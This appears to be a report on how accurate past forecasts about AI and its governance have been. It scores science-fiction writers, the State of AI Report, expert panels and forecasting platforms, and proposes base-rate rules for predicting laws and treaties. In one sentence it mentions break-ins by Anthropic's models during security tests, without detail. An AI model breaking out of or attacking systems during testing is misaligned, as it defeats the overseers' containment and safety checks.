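The same study distinguished "grind", progress that comes reliably from work and money, from "insight", which requires a new idea that nobody can schedule. Its example of insight was the Riemann hypothesis. The mathematician Levent Alpöge proved it with Anthropic's model Claude in November 2026, after companies had spent years improving such models. He released the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026) certified it. The case suggests that enough grind can help produce insight, which makes the distinction less useful for predicting AI. The distinction still applies to politics, where no amount of drafting guarantees that two parties will agree.

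### Three science fiction writers

Arb also examined predictions made at least thirty years ahead, in a study that Karnofsky commissioned and describes in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine*. The researchers gathered about a third of the non-fiction of Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein, extracted the predictions and paid people to help score them. In 1964, for example, Asimov correctly predicted that only unmanned craft would have landed on Mars by 2014, but wrongly predicted that ground vehicles would increasingly travel a foot or two above the road.

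Karnofsky gives results for all predictions and for those purely about what technology could do. The last column is this report's own calculation, which subtracts the second group from the first to leave predictions about how technology would interact with the economy or culture. All the figures leave out ambiguous cases.

| Writer | All correct | Technology alone | Economy and culture |
|---|---|---|---|
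| Asimov | 23 of 52 (44%) | 11 of 15 (73%) | 12 of 37 (32%) |
| Clarke | 129 of 277 (47%) | 85 of 167 (51%) | 44 of 110 (40%) |
| Heinlein | 19 of 60 (32%) | 14 of 34 (41%) | 5 of 26 (19%) |

All three forecasters were better at predicting machines than at predicting what people would do with them. Oversight is something people do, so this is some evidence that it is harder to predict over long periods than the machines themselves. But the comparison doesn't adjust for difficulty, so the social predictions may just have been bolder.

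Karnofsky judged the overall record "fine", but admitted that there is no clear benchmark for judging it. He also had a stake in the answer, because he had argued that people should take long-range forecasts about AI seriously. Markers can also disagree. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Spicer had an AI model repeat the exercise on one Asimov article, and the model gave the same score as Arb to only seven of the ten predictions that both had found.

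### The policy calls in the State of AI Report

One series of scored forecasts includes a fair number about governments. Each edition of the State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, since 2018 contains up to ten predictions for the coming year, which are graded in the next edition. The report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists 33 of the 69 graded so far as hits, 13 as partial and 23 as misses. Each prediction has a topic label, so the political ones can be counted separately.

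| Label | Predictions | Hits | Partial | Misses | Score with half credit for partials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy | 7 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 64% |
| Geopolitics | 7 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 43% |
| Research | 18 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 64% |
| All labels | 69 | 33 | 13 | 23 | 57% |

The State of AI Report (2026) wrote that it was better at predicting technology and its builders than dealmakers and governments. The counts support this for geopolitics but not for policy. Policy ties with research if partly correct predictions earn half a point, and trails it by 43 per cent to 56 if only fully correct ones count. That difference means very little with seven policy predictions, because a forecaster with a true hit rate anywhere from about 10 to 80 per cent could plausibly have scored three out of seven.

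The individual policy predictions are more informative than the average.

| Year | Prediction for the next twelve months | Published grade |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | An elected politician backs regulating advanced AI laboratories like biosafety laboratories | Miss |
| 2023 | A generative AI company is investigated over misuse in the US election | Partial |
| 2023 | US or British competition authorities investigate Microsoft's deal with OpenAI | Hit |
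| 2023 | Global AI governance makes little progress beyond voluntary commitments | Hit |
| 2024 | AI companies change how they collect data as lawsuits approach trial | Hit |
| 2024 | The EU's AI Act starts more softly than expected | Partial |
| 2025 | President Trump bans state AI laws by executive order and the Supreme Court strikes the order down | Partial |

One correct prediction was that little would change. Another was that an agency would open an inquiry, which it can do without anyone's consent. The least successful predictions depended on politicians or courts taking a new position. The grading is also generous in places. The State of AI Report marked the election prediction partly correct, explaining "Not yet, but there's still time". By the standard used for the other verdicts here, that prediction would be a miss, and this change alone lowers the policy score to 57 per cent.

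Several predictions about governments were right but early. In 2018 the writers expected access to Taiwanese and South Korean chip companies to become an explicit part of the trade war between the United States and China within a year. They marked this as a miss in 2019, three years before American export controls made chips central to the dispute. Their 2024 prediction that the AI Act would have a softer start was marked only partly correct in 2025, and in 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk AI systems.

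The difficulty of the predictions matters too. The State of AI Report says that most of them concern events with a low base rate, which would make a 48 per cent hit rate impressive. But in Metaculus' *How many State of AI Report 2020 predictions will be judged true* (2020), 31 outside forecasters expected about four of that year's eight predictions to succeed, and five did. This is weak evidence because it covers only one year, but it suggests that informed readers already considered a typical prediction about as likely as not to come true.

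### No change for institutions, trends for capabilities

These records suggest, as a working rule, that predictions about institutions should start from no change and predictions about AI capabilities from the existing trend. Capabilities tend to rise fairly smoothly because thousands of researchers contribute to them, and when one method stalls, others continue. A law needs particular people to agree at a particular time, so years pass with no change and then a great deal changes at once.

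Armstrong and colleagues proposed testing such patterns by imagining that history had gone slightly differently and asking whether the pattern would still hold. Computing power would have kept growing in almost any version of the past decade, but American AI policy depended on the November 2024 election, and a different result would probably have left President Biden's executive order in place.

The no-change rule works only over short periods. If a new law has the same chance *h* of passing each year, then

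$$P(\text{passes within } n \text{ years}) = 1-(1-h)^n$$

If a law has a 10 per cent chance of passing each year, someone who always says "no" to a one-year question can expect a Brier score of 0.10, hardly worse than the 0.09 from stating the true probability. Over ten years the law has a 65 per cent chance of passing, so saying "no" gives an expected score of 0.65, against 0.23 for the true probability.

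The EU's AI Act is an example. Someone who predicted each January from 2017 onwards that the EU would not adopt a general AI law that year would have been right seven times before being wrong in 2024. That is a high score, even though the one error was about the event people most wanted to know about. A prediction in 2017 that no such law would exist by 2026 would have been wrong.

China's internet regulator repeatedly went from first draft to binding rules within a year, so the no-change forecast suits institutions that need the consent of many parties better than those that can act alone. In the United States, the no-change forecast was more accurate than a straight-line trend for the 2025 counts of AI laws and regulations, but it would have missed the jump in state laws a year earlier.

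A forecast of "no change" can also be ambiguous once a law has a timetable. In late 2025, it could have meant that the EU's duties for high-risk AI systems would begin on schedule in August 2026, or that companies would still not have to comply with them.

Extrapolating trends in capabilities without judgement is no safer. Bostrom extrapolated the progress of Go programs and predicted that they would beat the world champion several years later than they did. *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in 2025, erred in the other direction by describing progress that speeds up sharply. The project's own review, *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), found that measured progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. The tournament's errors on hydrogen and carbon capture, like the slow progress of laundry-folding robots, suggest that optimism is riskier for technologies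 that depend on physical equipment.

A proper test of the working rule would need perhaps a hundred one-year questions about oversight in several countries and a hundred about capabilities, all written before anyone knew the answers. Each question would need a probability from both simple rules, trend extrapolation and the no-change forecast. The working rule would fail if, for several years running, trend extrapolation had the lower Brier score on oversight or the no-change forecast had the lower score on capabilities. Metaculus already has some of the data, and could score its questions on legislation and export bans separately from those on benchmarks. The test would have to run for several years because one event, such as the release of ChatGPT, can change the answers to many questions at once.

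## What the record implies for forecasts of AI governance made now

Some questions about oversight now have numerical forecasts, which hardly anybody made between 2014 and 2017. Most of these forecasts won't resolve for years, so we can't yet judge their accuracy. But we can check whether they have the faults that made the older ones hard to score, such as lacking a deadline or presenting a hope as a prediction.

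### When a government will block a release

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys the same group of people about AI every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of 339 experts, including computer scientists and economists. About 60 superforecasters and 1,400 members of the public also take part. The institute plans to run the panel for three years to track how people's views change. Earlier waves covered subjects such as robotics, AI research, and security and geopolitics.

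In the ninth wave, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when the United States, Britain or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25 per cent chance by 2028, 50 per cent by 2030 and 75 per cent by 2034. The median superforecaster also gave 50 per cent by 2030.

These figures imply a chance for each single year. If *F*(*a*) and *F*(*b*) are the chances of a restriction by dates *a* and *b*, the yearly chance between them is

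$$h = 1-\left(\frac{1-F(b)}{1-F(a)}\right)^{1/(b-a)}$$

Taking each date as the end of the year, that gives about 11 per cent a year until 2028, 18 per cent in 2029 and 2030, and 16 per cent after that. An expert with these views should bet against a restriction in any one year but expect one by the early 2030s. This fits the working rule that predictions about institutions should start by assuming no change only when they cover short periods.

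Panelists who expected an early restriction took Anthropic's decision to withhold its Mythos model as a sign that dangerous capabilities had arrived. They also cited Article 93 of the EU's AI Act, which since August 2026 has let the Commission require a company to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model. Those who expected a late restriction replied that governments have less reason to act if companies hold models back themselves, and that governments usually regulate a product's use rather than its publication. The American record supports the second group so far, since even California's frontier law can't stop a release. China already requires approval before a chatbot reaches the public, but the question did not cover China.

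The question still appeared to be open in early December. The tenth wave, which the institute reported in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, was about the benefits of AI and did not revisit the question. No American, British or EU authority is known to have formally blocked a first release since the survey. But the experts' figures imply only about a 6 per cent chance of such a block in the second half of 2026, so six months without one is almost no evidence for or against their forecasts.

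### The directive that did not count

The US directive on two Anthropic models came two days after the survey closed, but it did not count because the models were already public. Anyone who had expected Washington to intervene within weeks therefore got no credit, even though the government did intervene.

The question could miss an intervention in other ways. Officials might privately persuade a company to hold a model back, without any formal restriction. Or a government might block a release with export controls, and the institute would then have to decide whether national security counts as "safety grounds". The 50 per cent is therefore the chance of one narrow event, not the chance that a government restricts a powerful AI system by 2030.

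One remedy is to ask several versions of a question together, such as whether any government will restrict a frontier model, whether any will do so before release, and whether any will issue a formal order on stated safety grounds. Differences between the answers would show how much the forecast depends on the wording.

The institute had already run into a related problem. Its survey asked experts what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI progress when 2030 came, but the institute first reported the average answer, 23 per cent, as the chance experts gave to rapid progress by 2030. An expert certain that progress would be slow, and certain that 30 per cent of the panel would still call it rapid, would have been counted as giving rapid progress a 30 per cent chance. After readers objected, the institute revised its report and its launch post, *Introducing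 LEAP*.

### What experts want and what they expect

*Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a "Policy Delphi" on European AI governance, run in mid-2024. In a Delphi study, experts answer several rounds of questionnaires without knowing who else is taking part. The aim is usually agreement, but a Policy Delphi looks for disagreements. Of the 203 people invited, 29 took part, mostly academics, policymakers and staff of think tanks and campaign groups. Only two of the 22 people in the first round worked in industry.

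The experts rated how likely each development was and, separately, how desirable. Of those who answered, 86 per cent thought it desirable to have robust treaties or international bodies for AI by the end of the decade, but only 28 per cent thought it likely. None of them wanted AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years, but 81 per cent thought it would. About half wanted severe restrictions on larger models within a few years, and nearly half thought such restrictions unlikely.

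Asking the two questions separately improves on 2017, when the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots gave a treaty date that was partly a demand and partly a forecast. But separating them doesn't make the answers accurate. "Likely" was a point on a five-point scale rather than a probability, and people could argue in 2030 about whether a treaty was "robust".

The study also gives a small reason for caution about experts' priorities. In it, 84 per cent of the experts said giving regulators enough resources was important for keeping the AI Act up to date as technology changed. Writing technical standards with industry came fifth of six options. Two years later, the EU postponed its high-risk rules, and the missing standards were one of its reasons. Few of these experts seem to have seen the standards as the weak point, although their answers weren't a failed forecast, because the question was about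 flexibility rather than timing.

Respondents to a larger survey were similarly pessimistic about international rules. In *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power*, Brandt and Segal report 362 responses to a survey by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign policy institute, between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents placed AI governance in 2035 on a scale from fragmented to coherent, where full coherence meant that all major countries followed common, enforced rules. More than 80 per cent put it in the fragmented half, and the median was 29 out of 100. They split almost evenly over whether a few actors or dozens would be able to build frontier AI.

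The figure of 29 is not a probability, and no event in 2035 could show that it should have been 40. CFR also sorted the answers into four possible worlds, much as the Oxford workshop did in 2017, but CFR's scales at least show which world respondents expected. The sample was also narrow, as Pew's was in 2016. Of the respondents who gave details, 84 per cent lived in North America, slightly more than in Pew's canvassing, and 41 per cent were at least 65.

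### Questions on forecasting platforms

Forecasting platforms avoid some of these problems because every question has a deadline and someone has to decide the outcome. *Forecasted Questions* (RAND Forecasting Initiative, 2025) includes a question on whether the United States would introduce or expand export controls on AI chips, cloud access or model weights during 2025. In mid-December, with about two weeks left, forecasters put the probability at 9 per cent. Six months later, the US government applied export controls to the two Anthropic models. A deadline makes a forecast fair to score, but a forecast whose deadline falls six months before a policy change can mislead readers about where policy is heading.

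Crowds on these platforms have a good general record. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million resolved questions and contracts on four platforms. Events generally happened about as often as the crowds predicted, but the researchers found systematic bias in some highly consequential areas, which may or may not include AI law. Good calibration is also a modest achievement when most bills fail, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated by giving every bill the same correct base rate, without being able to tell a promising bill from a hopeless one.

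Good questions about AI policy are hard to write. *AI safety forecasting questions* (2023), a list commissioned by the funder Open Philanthropy, says that some of its own questions are unresolvable and that others are closer to research projects. A question about a US federal law could be more exact: "Will a statute that requires independent testing of frontier models before release become law by 31 December 2027?" Under the no-change rule, the forecast is no. The new Democratic majorities justify a higher estimate, but not a much higher one, because the president could veto the bill.

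Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but he lists conditional forecasts among the remaining challenges. Policymakers need these most, for example to judge whether governments would sign a treaty after a serious AI accident.

### A one-year check

Predictions for 2026 can almost be judged. In *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (McGuire, Duffy and colleagues), six CFR fellows described the year ahead. The verdicts below are new, and the first assumes that nothing unexpected happens in the last weeks of December.

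| Prediction for 2026 | Verdict | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Horowitz: large-scale binding international agreements are unlikely | Came true | The year's main international texts on AI were voluntary |
| Duffy: the EU's high-risk rules take full effect in August | Did not come true | The EU postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028 |
| McGuire: pressure to reverse looser chip exports to China will grow | Came true | Bipartisan bills in Congress, and tighter rules by November |
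| McGuire: if the trend holds, AI will carry out week-long projects by itself | Partly came true | AI found major proofs, some with human guidance |
| Duffy: "model welfare" will be to 2026 what general AI was to 2025 | Too vague to score | No measure of attention |

Horowitz's forecast matched the no-change rule and had a good reason behind it, the Trump administration's approach to the world. According to IAPS's *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, the United States and China have since agreed to set up a channel for notifying each other of AI incidents that could affect national security. This is useful but far from a large-scale agreement.

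Duffy's error is more instructive because she took the date from the law itself. By the new year the Commission had proposed the postponement, so the August date would hold only if that proposal didn't pass in time. A date in a statute is normally a good forecast, but forecasters should treat it as uncertain once the body that wrote the law has formally proposed to move it.

McGuire's forecast about chips did well. Its word "pressure" is vague, but the government went further than the forecast required. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* mentions a bipartisan bill that would give Congress a formal review of advanced chip sales to adversaries. In late November, AI Forecast Ledger's *The Wire* (2026) relayed a report that Nvidia had stopped sending AI chips to four South-East Asian countries after the United States tightened its restrictions.

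The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, wrote in *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026* that AI governance was entering its "first truly global phase" through the UN's new dialogue and scientific panel. The General Assembly had already created both bodies, so the Council was describing scheduled events more than forecasting.

### Turning a UN appeal into a forecast

The UN Secretary-General's proposal for a global framework within a year could be turned into a forecast that, by 23 November 2027, the UN General Assembly will have adopted a text explicitly described in its own wording as a global framework for managing AI risks. The Assembly's official record would show whether this had happened. A stricter version of the forecast also requires independent oversight, and the strictest requires both independent oversight and legal force. The percentages that follow are illustrative.

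The table of delays gives a starting point for estimating the chance of a binding treaty. The EU's AI Act took 3.8 years to bind anyone, and the Council of Europe's convention had not taken effect 3.5 years after work on it began. Adding twelve and a half years of talks on autonomous weapons gives one binding result in about twenty years of negotiation, or 5 per cent a year. The chance is lowest in the first year, when negotiators still have to write the text, and the UN lacks the EU's parliament and voting rules. An estimate of 1 per cent therefore seems reasonable for a UN treaty in its first year.

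A non-binding text is much easier to adopt than a binding one. UN bodies adopted worldwide texts on AI in at least three of the five years from 2021 to 2025, which suggests a 60 per cent chance in any given year. None of the three was a framework specifically for AI risks, so 40 per cent is a fairer starting estimate for such a framework.

No agreement has yet created independent oversight of AI that both the United States and China accept. Laplace's rule gives an event that has not happened in *n* years a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of happening in the following year. For the eight years from 2019 to 2026, that is 10 per cent. I think 5 per cent is more realistic, because the United States opposed even the appointment of a panel that only assesses evidence.

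The next step is to adjust for faster AI progress and recent incidents, such as the break-ins by Anthropic's models during security tests. If *b* is the starting chance and these developments multiply the odds by *k*, the new chance *p* satisfies

$$\frac{p}{1-p}=k\,\frac{b}{1-b}$$

| Meaning of "framework" | Start | Odds tripled | Odds multiplied by ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| A General Assembly text that binds nobody | 40% | 67% | 87% |
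| The same, with independent oversight that the United States and China accept | 5% | 14% | 34% |
| A treaty with that oversight, in force for both countries | 1% | 3% | 9% |

The definition matters more than the adjustment. Two people could agree about how much the incidents of 2026 had changed politics and still give forecasts of 67 and 3 per cent, because one had a General Assembly text in mind and the other a treaty. If the Assembly adopted a text, the 67 per cent forecast would earn a Brier score of 0.11, where lower is better. If the question turned out to require a treaty and none was adopted, the same forecast would score 0.45.

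Tripling the odds in every row probably overstates the chance of a treaty. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, China had binding rules on generative AI within nine months and the White House had an executive order within eleven. The international response in the same period was the non-binding Bletchley declaration. A shock seems to speed up national action and non-binding agreements much more than treaties.

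A forecaster can learn something in less than a year. *Future Indices*, from CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, describes a method for breaking a scenario into measurable near-term signs and comparing a crowd's forecasts of them with past trends. For the UN framework, one sign would be a draft text circulating before the dialogue meets in New York in 2027. Another would be the US and China sending negotiators rather than only observers. If neither has happened by the summer, the two stricter forecasts should fall close to zero.

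### Objections to using the past

AI is now advancing quickly, which is the obvious objection to using past delays as a guide. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters had expected slower progress than occurred, experts had made the same mistake to a lesser degree, and the heads of AI companies had been slightly too optimistic. In the panel's eighth wave, for example, reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert expected that by the end of 2026 AI would manage software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours, with 80 per cent reliability. The record when the survey opened in April was 1.5 hours. Before the survey closed in May, a new measurement put Anthropic's Mythos at 3.1 hours.

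Law won't necessarily speed up as much. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, compares two well-known scenarios with events and finds that their technical forecasts mostly held up while the political ones mostly did not. In *What 2026 Looks Like*, written in 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo correctly predicted that chatbots would turn into agents, but he also expected a surge of AI propaganda and an internet split along ideological lines. *AI 2027* predicted that China would centralise its AI laboratories by mid-2026, but DeepSeek and its rivals still compete. Nardo concludes that people with good forecasting records on AI earned them on technical questions, while politics will increasingly decide how AI goes. This also limits how well Todd's scores can predict who will be right about oversight.

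Governments pay more attention to AI than they used to, and Democratic control of Congress from January 2027 is a change that base rates from 2017 don't reflect. But governments were also paying attention in 2023, and Congress still has not passed a comprehensive statute. Attention has predicted hearings, summits and executive orders better than it has predicted laws that need many people's consent. A forecaster who expects 2027 to be different should be able to identify which legislators' votes have changed.

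The small size of the sample from 2014 to 2017 is a harder objection to answer, but a forecaster can borrow evidence from other fields. *Long range subjective probability* examines forecasts of slow-moving developments in world politics that specialists and generalists made in 1988 and 1997, looking 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists were better than generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not at predicting changes to national borders. Accuracy also fell faster as forecasts looked further ahead on subjects where specialists had no advantage in shorter-range forecasts.

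Controls on AI chips and models somewhat resemble nuclear proliferation, where a few states matter and specialists know their capabilities. A bill in Congress may be more like a border change, which can depend on a single election or crisis. If so, expert knowledge should help more with long-range forecasts of export controls than with those of federal law. The panel could test this by asking its experts and superforecasters about both.
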